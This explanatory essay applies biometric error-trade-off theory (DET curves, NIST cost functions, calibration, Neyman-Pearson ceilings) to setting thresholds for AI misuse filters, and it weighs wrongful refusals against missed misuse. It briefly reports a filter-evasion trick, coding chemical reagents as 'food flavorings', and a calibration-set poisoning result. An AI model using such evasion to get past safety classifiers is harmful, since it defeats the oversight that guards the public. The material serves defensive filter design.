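# Setting the threshold of AI misuse filters: what the false-accept and false-reject trade-off in biometrics teaches, and whether the two errors cost the same

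## How a threshold trades false accepts against false rejects

A biometric system checks who someone is from a physical trait, such as a fingerprint or a face. The designers of a phone lock, for example, have to decide how close a match to require before the phone opens. No setting keeps out every stranger and always admits the owner. Requiring a closer match lets in fewer strangers, but the owner more often has to try again or type a passcode, while accepting a looser match has the opposite effect.

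AI companies face a similar choice. Many run a misuse filter, a classifier that screens requests to an AI model, or the model's answers, and blocks those it scores as harmful. A strict filter blocks some nurses and chemistry students as well as people who want to poison someone, while a lax one lets some of the poisoners through. Engineers have worked on the biometric version of this problem for decades and have exact terms and measurements for it, so this section begins there.

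### Two sets of scores that overlap

*A Tale of Two Errors*, a post by a fingerprint researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains how a phone lock works. When the owner sets up the phone, the software turns several captures of a finger or face into a mathematical representation called a template. At each later attempt to unlock the phone, the software creates a new template and computes a score for its similarity to the stored one. The phone opens if the score is above a fixed value, called the threshold.

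NIST tests such software on millions of pairs of images and divides the scores into two sets. Genuine scores come from two images of the same person, and impostor scores come from images of two different people. If every genuine score were higher than every impostor score, a threshold set between the two sets would produce no errors.

In practice the two sets of scores overlap. A genuine comparison never gives a perfect match, according to the National Academies (the US scientific advisory bodies), because image quality varies and people age, put on glasses or wear masks. Some impostor scores are high because some people look alike. Identical twins are the obvious example, at 3 or 4 in every 1,000 births. Face recognition also sometimes confuses people born in the same country much more often than people from distant ones, according to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance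 testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard for such tests.

The trade-off arises because the owner's scores overlap with strangers' scores. Suppose the designers raise the threshold from 60 to 70. Comparisons that score between 60 and 70 used to open the phone and now don't, while all other outcomes stay the same. Some of those comparisons came from strangers, so false accepts fall, but others came from the owner, so false rejects rise. Moving the threshold can reduce one error without increasing the other only if the scores between the old and new thresholds all come from strangers or all come from the owner, and a sensible designer will already have made any such change. Lowering both errors at once takes something other than the threshold, such as a better sensor or comparison algorithm, that separates the two sets of scores further.

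Suppose, using invented numbers, that impostor and genuine scores each follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, with impostor scores centred on 0 and genuine scores on 4. A threshold of 2 then admits 2.3% of strangers and rejects the owner 2.3% of the time. Raising the threshold to 3 admits 0.13% of strangers, about a seventeenth as many, but rejects the owner on 16% of attempts. Real systems separate the scores much better. As an illustration of a good setting for a phone, NIST suggests one stranger admitted in 10,000 tries and one rejection of the owner in 100,000.

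### What the rates count

Biometrics has two pairs of error rates that people often confuse. Biometric Solutions' *Performance of Biometrics*, an introductory web page, treats the pairs as synonyms, but ISO/IEC distinguishes them.

The false match rate is the share of completed comparisons between different people that end in "match". The false non-match rate is the share of completed comparisons of a person with their own template that end in "non-match". Both rates measure only the comparison algorithm.

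The false accept rate and the false reject rate describe whole transactions: someone walks up, claims to be a certain person, and the system lets them in or doesn't. A transaction can go wrong before any comparison takes place, because the scanner fails to get a usable image. It can also include several attempts. For a system that allows one attempt, ISO/IEC gives these formulas:

- false reject rate = failure-to-acquire rate + false non-match rate × (1 − failure-to-acquire rate)
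- false accept rate = false match rate × (1 − failure-to-acquire rate)

Suppose the scanner fails on 2% of attempts, the false non-match rate is 1% and the false match rate is 0.1%. The false reject rate is then 2.98%, nearly three times the false non-match rate, while the false accept rate is 0.098%, almost the same as the false match rate. If the system allowed three attempts and they were independent, the owner would fail all three only about once in 38,000 transactions, and a stranger's chance of being accepted would roughly triple, to 0.29%. Changing the number of attempts therefore also trades one error for the other, without moving the threshold. But independence is a poor assumption. A cut finger that fails once will probably fail three times, and ISO/IEC warns that such estimates can be quite inaccurate and requires testers to measure multi-attempt transactions directly.

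Neither rate means much on its own. The OECD's catalogue of AI metrics points out that a system can bring its false accept rate to zero by rejecting everybody. For that reason, ISO/IEC has testers report both rates at the same threshold. Its standard also excludes deliberate attackers. The "impostors" in a normal test present their own fingers and don't try to imitate anyone, so a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 applies to a random stranger and is little help in predicting whether the system would stop a thief with a mould of the owner's fingerprint.

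### Curves and the equal error rate

Each threshold produces one pair of error rates, called its operating point. To trace the curve of all operating points, a tester sorts the scores and tries each one as the threshold, counting the impostor scores at or above it (false accepts) and the genuine scores below it (false rejects).

The older way to plot the trade-off is the ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic), with the false alarm rate along the bottom and the rate of correct detections up the side. A perfect system sits in the top left corner, and good systems crowd so close to it that they are hard to tell apart. In 1997 Martin, Doddington and colleagues proposed a replacement for use in their own field, speaker and language recognition, in *The DET Curve in Assessment of Detection Task Performance*. Their DET curve (detection error trade-off) plots an error rate on each axis, so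 that both kinds of error are treated the same way, and stretches both axes according to the normal distribution.

The stretching replaces each error rate with its normal deviate, the point on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, below which that share of the area lies. An error rate of 50% sits at 0, 16% at −1, 2.3% at −2 and 0.13% at −3. The step from 2.3% to 0.13% is therefore as long as the step from 16% to 2.3%, whereas on an ordinary axis it would nearly vanish.

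This choice of axes also explains why the curves are nearly straight. Suppose impostor scores are centred on *u*₀ and genuine scores on *u*₁, both normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is *c*. The false match rate is the area of the impostor curve above *c*, and its deviate is *u*₀ − *c*. The false non-match rate is the area of the genuine curve below *c*, and its deviate is *c* − *u*₁. When the two deviates are added, *c* cancels, so their sum is *u*₀ − *u*₁ at every threshold. Plotting one against the other therefore gives a straight line with a slope of −1. If the two sets of scores have different spreads, the line is still straight but has a different slope.

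Martin and colleagues found that real curves were roughly straight over a wide part of their range, and took a straight line as visual confirmation that the scores were normal. This is slightly too strong, because the curve depends only on the order of the scores. A straight line shows only that some rescaling would make both sets of scores normal. ISO/IEC now treats the ROC curve as a form of the DET curve and allows logarithmic axes as well, but advises against linear axes where error rates span several orders of magnitude.

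The equal error rate is the error rate at the point on the curve where the two rates are equal. In the invented example above, it is 2.3%. It is a popular figure because it summarizes the whole curve in one number, and a lower number generally means the system tells people apart better.

The equal error rate can mislead even as a way to compare systems. Suppose the system above, A, is compared with a system B that has the same impostor scores but genuine scores centred on 6 with a standard deviation of 2. Both have an equal error rate of 2.3%. If each is set to admit one stranger in 1,000, B does better, rejecting its owner about 7% of the time against A's 18%. But if each may reject its owner only once in 1,000 attempts, A does better, admitting 18% of strangers against B's 57%.

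The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false-accept and false-reject rates are equal. It is no guide to where to set the threshold, because there is no general reason to want a phone to reject its owner at the same rate as it admits strangers. The right setting depends on how bad each mistake is and how often strangers try, and the curve shows neither. ISO/IEC has deprecated the equal error rate as a summary figure and asks that any single-number score reflect factors such as the consequences of errors and the security level the system needs.

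### What a misuse filter scores

A misuse filter turns a score into a decision in the same way, but it scores text. It is usually a smaller AI system that runs alongside the model it protects. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes such filters for Claude Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models. They are meant to catch requests for potentially harmful cybersecurity work and harmful material in the model's answers.

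Some filters score only the prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It is a probe, a very small classifier whose input is the internal activations that Gemini already computes as it processes a prompt, so running it adds almost no computation. The probe produces a number between 0 and 1, and if it exceeds a threshold *τ*, the system can run a countermeasure instead of continuing with the answer. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks partly because the domain is hard. Harmful prompts look very much like the everyday requests of people who defend networks, and somewhat like ordinary coding questions, so the scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlap, as genuine and impostor scores do in biometrics.

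Other filters score the answer too. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. At every token (a word or piece of a word), the answer classifier gives a new score that estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as a score passes the threshold. The stop can't be undone, so the highest score anywhere in the answer determines whether it is blocked, and one stray high score is enough to block a harmless answer. To guard against this, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) averages the scores of neighbouring tokens in its probes.

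They also stopped judging the answer without the prompt. Attackers had gotten the model to write "food flavorings" as a code for chemical reagents, and a classifier given only the answer could not detect the substitution. The exchange classifier that replaced it scores the prompt alone, then scores the prompt and answer together as the answer is generated.

Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes a filter that scores both how likely content is to be harmful and how severe the harm might be, and notes that content can score high on one and low on the other. A fingerprint matcher has no equivalent of the severity score. Some companies also let customers choose the threshold. According to Google's *Safety settings*, developers who use Gemini can choose "Block few", "Block some" or "Block most" for each category of content.

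When a filter fires, the user sees a refusal, either before the answer starts or partway through it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, explains that the response normally names the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio", and warns that benign work can trigger these categories. The developer can arrange for a different model to take over the request, or the user can reword the message and try again. Because users can retry, a filter's error rate per request differs from its error rate per person, just as a biometric system's error rate per comparison differs from its error rate per transaction. Retrying can let an honest user through after a minute's delay, but it also gives an attacker another chance with each new wording.

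### The same words for opposite mistakes

"False positive" means opposite things in biometrics and misuse filtering, because a "positive" is whatever the detector is meant to find. An identity check is meant to find the right person, so a false positive lets an impostor in, whereas a misuse filter is meant to find harmful requests, so a false positive blocks a harmless one.

| | Identity check | Misuse filter |
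|---|---|---|
| A high score means | probably the right person | probably a harmful request |
| The system lets through what it should stop | false accept, false match, "false positive"; "false alarm" in Martin and colleagues | **missed misuse**, "false negative" |
| The system stops what it should let through | false reject, false non-match, "false negative"; "miss" in Martin and colleagues | **wrongful refusal**, "false positive"; "overtriggering" in Kramár and colleagues |
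| A higher threshold brings | fewer false accepts, more false rejects | fewer wrongful refusals, more missed misuse |

The last row is easy to misread. A high threshold makes a phone strict but a misuse filter lenient, because a score above the threshold unlocks the phone but makes the filter block the request. Charts can cause the same confusion. ISO/IEC puts the false positive rate on the horizontal axis of a DET curve, so that axis shows the rate of admitted impostors for a biometric system but the rate of blocked harmless requests for a misuse filter.

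A **missed misuse** is a harmful request that the filter lets through, the counterpart of a false accept. A **wrongful refusal** is a harmless request that the filter blocks or diverts, the counterpart of a false reject. These terms avoid the confusion because they describe what happened to the request, not what the detector was built to find.

A company's count of false positives can leave out some wrongful refusals. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines false positives as cases where the classifier fires on content outside its intended scope. That scope deliberately includes dual-use requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, such as those about virology and toxicology. If a vaccine researcher asks an honest question about virology and the filter diverts it, the researcher has been wrongly refused, but the refusal is not a false positive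 under this definition because the filter worked as its designers intended.

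## The view that the threshold follows from stated costs and a base rate

Decision theory offers a way to choose an operating point on a DET curve. Someone states how bad each kind of error is and how often harmful requests arrive, and the best threshold is the one with the lowest average cost.

The best reply to the objection that nobody knows these numbers for AI misuse is that choosing a threshold involves assumptions about them even when they are left unstated. Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart (2021) make this argument about voice recognition in *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?* In their view, engineers who avoid the question by fixing the false-accept rate at, say, 1% are still taking costs and the base rate into account, but crudely, and a badly chosen rate can do exactly the same damage as a badly chosen cost. If higher scores always mean stronger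 evidence of misuse, then any threshold minimizes expected cost under some set of costs. A company that picks a threshold has therefore assigned a cost to a wrongful refusal, even if nobody there has worked out what it is.

### From two prices to one threshold

The average cost of running a misuse filter has two parts, one for each error:

expected cost per request = base rate × cost of a missed misuse × miss rate + (1 − base rate) × cost of a wrongful refusal × wrongful-refusal rate

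Only the ratio of the two costs matters for choosing a threshold, so it is convenient to count a wrongful refusal as 1 unit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 request in 100,000 is harmful and that a missed misuse is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. A million requests then include 10 harmful ones. With no filter they cost 100,000 units, and a filter that blocked everything would cost 999,990. (Adding up refusals in this way assumes that many small costs to different people can equal one large cost, which is disputed.)

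The threshold comes from looking at a single request. Let *q* be the probability that it is harmful, given its score. Blocking it costs (1 − *q*) × the cost of a wrongful refusal, on average, and letting it through costs *q* × the cost of a missed misuse. Blocking is cheaper when

*q* ÷ (1 − *q*) > cost of a wrongful refusal ÷ cost of a missed misuse

If allowing a harmful request is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, a request is worth blocking once its chance of being harmful passes about 1 in 10,000. Most requests start far below that threshold, so it is less strict than it sounds.

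Bayes' theorem connects *q* to the score. The odds that a request is harmful, once its score is known, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that score is for a harmful request than for a harmless one. The odds beforehand are base rate ÷ (1 − base rate). Substituting them gives the rule:

block if likelihood ratio > [(1 − base rate) × cost of a wrongful refusal] ÷ [base rate × cost of a missed misuse]

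With the invented numbers, the right-hand side is 99,999 ÷ 10,000, or almost exactly 10. Choosing the action with the lower expected cost on each request also gives the lowest average cost over all requests, as *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) points out for such decisions in general.

The likelihood ratio on the left of the rule depends on how well the filter tells harmful requests from harmless ones, and *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes that it stays the same when the base rate or the costs change. The right-hand side consists of judgements about the world in which the filter runs. It equals the cost of refusing all the harmless requests divided by the cost of letting all the harmful ones through. A company could estimate that quotient directly, without settling on a base rate or a cost per incident.

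### The slope of the curve

The same rule picks out a point on the ROC curve, which for a misuse filter plots the catch rate against the wrongful-refusal rate. If the company lowers the threshold slightly, the filter also blocks the requests that scored just below the old threshold. The catch rate rises in proportion to how common that score is among harmful requests, and the wrongful-refusal rate rises in proportion to how common it is among harmless ones. The curve's slope is therefore the likelihood ratio at the threshold, and the best operating point is where the slope equals the right-hand side of the rule. Lowering the threshold catches enough extra misuse to justify the extra refusals only where the curve is steeper than that.

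Medical researchers use this condition to decide whom to treat. *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C* sets cut-offs for a test of liver stiffness at the point where the slope equals harm ÷ benefit × (1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence. This is the same rule as the one for misuse filters, but in different terms. "Harm" is the loss from treating someone who didn't need it, and "benefit" is what a patient loses if the doctor misses the disease.

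The threshold should depend on the slope of the curve at the chosen point, because that slope describes the marginal request, the one that barely gets blocked. It is easy to confuse with the slope of a straight line from the origin to that point, and *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* describes a long-standing confusion between the two in the medical literature. The line's slope is the catch rate divided by the wrongful-refusal rate, which is an average over everything the filter blocks, including the blatant cases. In the example that follows, someone who set this average to 10 would refuse about 9.5% of harmless requests, when the right answer is 1.2%.

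### A worked example

Let harmless requests have scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and harmful ones a normal distribution with mean 3, both with a variance of 1. The likelihood ratio at score *s* is the height of the harmful curve divided by the height of the harmless one:

exp(−(*s* − 3)² ÷ 2) ÷ exp(−*s*² ÷ 2) = exp(3*s* − 4.5)

Solving for the score gives *s* = 1.5 + ln(likelihood ratio) ÷ 3. A likelihood ratio of 1 corresponds to a score of 1.5, halfway between the means, and each tenfold increase in the ratio raises the threshold by ln(10) ÷ 3, or 0.77. The costs in the table again assume the invented figures of 1 harmful request in 100,000 and a cost ratio of 10,000.

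| Likelihood-ratio threshold | Score threshold | Wrongful refusals | Missed misuse | Cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 23% | 1.2% | 233,000 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 73,500 |
| 10 | 2.27 | 1.2% | 23% | 34,900 |
| 100 | 3.04 | 0.12% | 51% | 52,600 |
| 1,000 | 3.80 | 0.007% | 79% | 79,000 |
| no filter | – | 0% | 100% | 100,000 |

A threshold of 10 has the lowest total cost, as the rule predicts. At that setting the filter misses nearly a quarter of the misuse, but that is only 2.3 misses in a million requests, which cost 23,200 units. It also wrongly refuses 11,700 requests. Moving to the equal error rate would prevent 1.7 of those misses but add about 55,000 wrongful refusals, which would raise the total under the stated costs. The strictest setting in the table costs more than twice as much as having no filter.

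The threshold depends on the base rate and the cost ratio only in combination. A base rate of 1 harmful request in 100,000 with a cost ratio of 10,000 gives a threshold of about 10. So do 1 in 1,000 with a cost ratio of 100 and 1 in 11 with equal costs. Two people can therefore disagree widely about how common misuse is and how bad it is and still agree on the threshold.

Default rules for setting thresholds make an implicit choice about this combination of costs and base rate. One popular default maximizes the Youden index, which is the catch rate plus the share of harmless requests let through, minus one. This minimizes the sum of the two error rates, so it puts the threshold at a likelihood ratio of 1. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), which studies classifiers that guard language models, uses the Youden index to pick what it calls the optimal threshold, on a test set of 100 harmful and 100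 harmless texts. On that even mix, this treats both errors as equally bad. If the same filter ran on traffic with 1 harmful request in 100,000, the same threshold would be optimal only if missing a harmful request were 99,999 times as bad as wrongly refusing a harmless one. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* criticizes the index's use in medical testing on the same grounds, because the implied cost ratio changes with the population and probably does not always match what the decision maker wants. It recommends that researchers state their cost ratio instead.

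*Beyond Red-Teaming* also reports a "pessimistic" threshold, set at the lowest score of any known harmful text so that the filter catches all such texts. As a general policy, this would be justified only if a miss were infinitely worse than a wrongful refusal, because it allows any number of wrongful refusals to avoid one more miss.

### NIST's detection cost function

Biometrics has decades of experience with stated prices. NIST has run evaluations of speaker recognition since 1996, in which the task is to decide whether a particular person, the target, is speaking in a recording. A miss is a failure to notice the target, and a false alarm is a report of the target when someone else is speaking. This is closer to misuse filtering than a phone lock is, because the system searches for something rare among many things that resemble it. NIST ranks systems with a detection cost function:

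cost = miss cost × target rate × miss rate + false-alarm cost × (1 − target rate) × false-alarm rate

NIST (2010), in its plan for that year's evaluation, lists the historical values as a miss cost of 10, a false-alarm cost of 1 and a target rate of 0.01. The cost is then 0.1 × the miss rate + 0.99 × the false-alarm rate. A miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but recordings of other people outnumber recordings of the target by 99 to 1, so a percentage point of false alarms adds 9.9 times as much to the cost as a percentage point of misses. The matching likelihood-ratio threshold is 9.9.

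For the main test in 2010, NIST switched to equal costs and a target rate of 0.001, which raises the threshold to 999. Engineers seem to have responded to the change, as Greenberg, Martin and colleagues (2011) found lower false-alarm rates in many of the systems in *Report on performance results in the NIST 2010 speaker recognition evaluation*. NIST also had to enlarge the test. According to Martin and Greenberg (2010), in *The 2010 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation (SRE10)*, the operating point with the lowest cost now typically had a false-alarm rate between 0.01% and 0.1%. Under a rule of thumb that an estimate needs about 30 errors, measuring a rate of 0.1% takes about 30,000 recordings of the wrong person for each test condition. NIST supplied about 300,000 where it could.

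NIST's most recent evaluation was in 2024, according to the speaker-recognition workshop Odyssey 2026. It kept equal costs and used two target rates, 0.01 and 0.005, which correspond to thresholds of 99 and 199 (NIST, 2024). A system's main score is its average cost over the two rates. The *Evaluation Plan* for TidyVoice, a 2026 speaker-verification competition, also uses equal costs and a target rate of 0.01.

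Equal costs can produce very unequal error rates. In the two-normal example, where both errors cost the same, a threshold of 99 produces false alarms on 0.12% of harmless items and misses 51% of harmful ones, so the miss rate is more than 400 times the false-alarm rate. If only 1 request in 100,000 were harmful, equal costs would give a threshold of about 100,000, and the filter would catch only 1% of misuse. Anyone who thinks a filter of this quality is worth running on such traffic must believe that a miss is far worse than a mistaken refusal.

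NIST also stipulates the target rate instead of estimating it from the test data. In one telephone condition in 2010, the target was speaking in 708 of about 30,400 trials, or 2.3%, while the cost function assumed 0.1%. The two rates can differ because testers measure each error rate separately, on its own kind of recording, and apply the weights afterwards. A company can likewise test its misuse filter on as many harmful prompts as it can collect and then weight the results to match real traffic.

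NIST also divides each system's cost by the cost of the better of two trivial policies, always accepting or always rejecting. A result above 1 means users would do better to ignore the system. In the worked example, the threshold of 10 gives 0.35 and the threshold of 0.1 gives 2.3.

### Calibrated scores

In a 2007 chapter on application-independent evaluation, David van Leeuwen and Niko Brümmer objected that NIST's cost function describes only one application because it uses one set of error costs. A bank that verifies callers and a police unit that searches intercepted calls face different base rates and different error costs. A system tuned to NIST's costs may serve neither, and its rank in the evaluation may not show which of them it would suit.

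They propose that the system output a likelihood ratio and leave the decision to the user. The bank and the police can then each work out their own threshold from the formula and apply it to the same output. The output must be calibrated, meaning that a value of 10 is ten times as likely when the target is speaking as when someone else is. NIST has moved in this direction. In 2010 it required a yes-or-no decision on every recording and suggested that scores take the form of log likelihood ratios. In 2024 it required log likelihood ratios and applied the thresholds itself.

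Calibrating a score can be simple. Engineers collect scores whose correct labels they know and fit a function that turns each score into a likelihood ratio. In the two-normal example, the logarithm of that ratio is a linear function of the score, 3*s* − 4.5, and the speaker verifier that Brümmer and colleagues tested also used a linear function. The fitting doesn't change the order of the scores, so it leaves the ROC and DET curves unchanged, but it helps the user find the right point on them.

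NIST's 2010 plan included a log-likelihood-ratio cost, which measures calibration across all applications at once. It averages log₂(1 + 1/*r*) over recordings of the target and log₂(1 + *r*) over recordings of other people, where *r* is the system's likelihood ratio, and then takes the mean of the two averages. A perfect system gets 0, and a system that always outputs a ratio of 1, and so gives no information, gets 1. Confident mistakes raise the result sharply. A recording of the target that receives a ratio of 1 in 1,000 contributes a term of about 10 to its average, compared with 1 for a recording that receives a ratio of 1.

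Calibration matters even more for misuse filters because developers often train them on a mix of prompts that looks nothing like real traffic. Suppose a filter is trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts and is well calibrated for that mix. It will give a prompt with a likelihood ratio of 10 a 91% probability of being harmful. In traffic where 1 prompt in 100,000 is harmful, the same prompt has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. Both figures are correct for their own base rate, and a user who knows both base rates can convert one into the other. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, counts this as a main benefit of calibration, because the user can adjust the threshold directly for new costs or base rates and the calibration itself "only needs to be done once".

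Calibrating once is not enough, because calibration holds only while the scores keep behaving as they did. Brümmer and colleagues ran one verifier on three sets of recordings. On the cleanest speech, the scores separated people very well, with an equal error rate of about 0.1%. Yet they were so badly calibrated that, over part of the range, the system made more errors than guessing from the base rate alone. A second verifier, with a more complex scoring stage and more varied training data, was much better calibrated on all three sets.

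AI filters have the same weakness. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that current guard models, which are language models that classify prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, were miscalibrated. A standard correction is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a fitted number. Fitting that number requires labelled examples, which the paper notes may not exist for what real users type.

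Updating the underlying model can also change a filter's error rate at a fixed threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes of the kind that Google DeepMind built for Gemini. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with an updated version without changing the probe or threshold. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, so a company that monitored only the ranking would have missed this increase. The area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of ranking, changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 main comparisons.

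If an update shifted all the scores in the two-normal example far enough to raise wrongful refusals from 1% to 15%, the effective likelihood-ratio threshold would fall from about 12 to about 0.25. The filter would behave as if someone had decided that misuse was nearly 50 times as bad as before. A company that worries about its guess at the cost ratio should worry at least as much about drift in its scores.

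Shire and Kim brought the wrongful-refusal rate back to its target by re-setting the threshold on stored harmless prompts. The stored set needs protection, because when they replaced 1% of a set of 1,000 prompts with harmful ones that scored especially high, the re-set threshold caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. Re-setting corrects only the wrongful-refusal rate. Restoring true likelihood ratios requires fresh scores for both harmful and harmless prompts, since the ratio depends on both distributions.

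### When the numbers are wrong

Nobody knows the base rate or the cost ratio of AI misuse, but the worked example shows how much an error in either would matter. If the true values are the ones in the table, the best threshold is 10. A company that overestimates either number tenfold will set the threshold at 1, and a company that underestimates either tenfold will set it at 100. Each of these errors moves the threshold by 0.77 on the score scale, about a quarter of the distance between the two means.

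The error reduces the saving, but the filter is still worth having. At the best threshold, it saves about 65,000 units per million requests compared with no filter. It keeps 41% of that saving with the overestimate and 73% with the underestimate. If the company overestimates one number tenfold and underestimates the other tenfold, the mistakes cancel and it loses nothing. If both mistakes go the same way, the threshold becomes 0.1 or 1,000. The lenient setting still saves about a fifth of what a cost-free filter could save, while the strict one is much worse than no filter.

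A better filter makes wrong guesses matter less. If the harmful scores had a mean of 6 instead of 3, a tenfold error would move the threshold by only 0.38. The cost per million requests would be about 800 at the best setting and 1,400 to 1,500 after a tenfold error in either direction, compared with 100,000 with no filter. Work on separating the scores can therefore partly replace work on estimating the costs of the two errors.

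This is a good answer to the objection that the inputs are uncertain by a factor of ten or so. It is weaker when informed people disagree by much more, as they may about an AI model's help with a biological weapon. If the cost ratio could be anywhere from 100 to 1,000,000, the threshold in the example could be anywhere from 1,000 down to 0.1, and the filter could refuse anywhere from 0.007% to 23% of harmless requests.

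The method still produces an answer in that situation, because minimizing expected cost means averaging over the possible cost ratios. Suppose a company thinks ratios of 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 are equally likely. The average is about 337,000 and the threshold is about 0.3, so the filter refuses 14% of harmless requests and misses 3% of misuse. But nearly all of that average comes from the largest guess. Replacing 1,000,000 with 10,000,000 would cut the threshold almost tenfold, while removing the guess of 100 would raise the average by half. When the guesses span several orders of magnitude, the threshold depends mainly on the highest ratio that anyone takes seriously.

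## The view that one error rate should be capped and the other minimised

Some people respond to such wide disagreement about how harmful each error is by capping one error rate and making the other as low as the system allows, without naming a cost ratio. They doubt that anyone can say how many failed unlocks are as bad as one break-in, let alone how many wrongful refusals are as bad as a mass poisoning.

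### The Neyman-Pearson approach

Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed it for testing hypotheses. A drug trial might limit the chance of approving a useless drug to 5% and use the test most likely to detect a useful one. Researchers on classifiers took up the idea only in the 21st century, according to *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* (2021). However, *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (Huang, 2026) traces it in the statistics literature back to 1950.

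If the ceiling is on wrongful refusals, the designers of a misuse filter have to solve this problem, where α is the ceiling:

minimise the miss rate, subject to wrongful-refusal rate ≤ α

By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best filter blocks every request whose likelihood ratio exceeds a cutoff, set so that the share of harmless requests blocked equals the allowance α. The cost-based rule has the same form, so the two approaches rank requests in the same order and differ only in where they place the cutoff. In practice, designers who want a 0.1% ceiling score a large set of harmless requests and put the threshold at the score that only one in a thousand exceeds.

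The best argument for ceilings is that some harms can't be credibly quantified. Huang writes that errors in medical tests cause harms such as anxiety and pain that "resist precise cost quantification". Setting a ceiling also doesn't require knowing the base rate of misuse, because each error rate is measured on only one kind of request. A company can set a ceiling on wrongful refusals using only harmless traffic, which it has in abundance. Outsiders can also check whether a system stays under its ceiling. A laboratory can test whether a scanner admits fewer than 1 stranger in 10,000, but it can't test whether the manufacturer judged the relative harm of the two errors correctly.

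A ceiling is an odd description of what people care about, though. Under a 0.1% ceiling, a filter that refuses 0.11% of harmless requests is unacceptable however much more misuse it stops, and cutting that rate from 0.1% to 0.01% counts as no improvement.

### Ceilings in biometrics

Biometric systems are usually set up by capping one error rate and minimising the other. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the latest revision of SP 800-63B, set rules for signing in to online services. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, certifies fingerprint and face readers under its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* gives figures for the company's own devices.

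| | Strangers accepted, at most | Genuine users rejected, at most |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | 1 in 10,000 (required) | 5% (recommended) |
| FIDO Alliance, Levels 1 and 2 | 1 in 100 in the laboratory | 7% in the laboratory |
| FIDO Alliance, Levels 1+ and 2+ | 1 in 10,000 in the laboratory | 5% in the laboratory |
| Apple, Face ID | 1 in 1,000,000 | no figure |
| Apple, Touch ID with one finger | 1 in 50,000 | no figure |

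NIST's figures apply to single comparisons and FIDO's to whole transactions. At Levels 1 and 2, manufacturers must also attest from their own data that they meet the stricter pair of limits. (One paragraph of FIDO's document gives the stricter laboratory limit on false accepts to Levels 2 and 2+ instead. The table above follows FIDO's own table, which fits the test sizes better: 245 subjects at the "plus" levels and 25 at the others.)

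NIST's guidelines come closest to the textbook approach. They cap false matches at 1 in 10,000 but only recommend a limit of 5% on false non-matches. NIST reasons that a user who gets a false non-match can often try again or sign in another way, and the guidelines require services to offer a non-biometric alternative. This is a judgement about how much harm each error does, made without numbers. The recommended limit is also 5,000 times the rate in NIST's post on phone locks, which paired the same false-match rate with one false reject in 100,000.

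Apple doesn't specify a limit for false rejects. After five failed matches the device asks for a passcode, so an owner who is falsely rejected loses a few seconds typing it. Owners can trade one error for the other by enrolling more fingers. Enrolling five raises the chance that a random stranger can unlock the device to as much as 1 in 10,000.

FIDO sets firm limits on both error rates and requires the laboratory to test them at the same threshold. Meeting both limits depends mainly on the technology, since a poor enough system will fail at every threshold. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with equal standard deviations, a false-accept rate of 0.01% and a false-reject rate of 5% would require means about 5.4 standard deviations apart. The filter in the worked example, whose means are 3 standard deviations apart, could not meet both limits.

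The published reasons for these ceilings have little to do with how bad a break-in is and more to do with what manufacturers can achieve and laboratories can measure. NIST has tightened its old limit on false matches, which was 1 in 1,000, and Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* attributes the change to better technology and a wish to align with standards such as FIDO's. In a related FIDO scheme, which checks a selfie against an identity document, the stricter limit is 1 in 3,000, and a note ties that figure to the test's 100 subjects. The limits on false rejects have also varied. Google's rules for Android phones strongly recommended at most 10% in 2015, according to Biometric Update's *Google updates Android 6.0 requirements for fingerprint sensors*, while FIDO set 3% in a 2017 draft and 5% in its 2020 edition.

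### Which error a misuse filter should cap

The usual advice is to cap the rate of the worse error. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) describes the approach this way, and biometrics follows it by capping false accepts. The equivalent for a misuse filter would be to cap the rate of missed misuse.

Anthropic's researchers capped the other error, false rejects. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, they set the threshold of each competing filter so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public set of real chats. They then measured robustness by paying people to attack the filters and counting the successful attacks.

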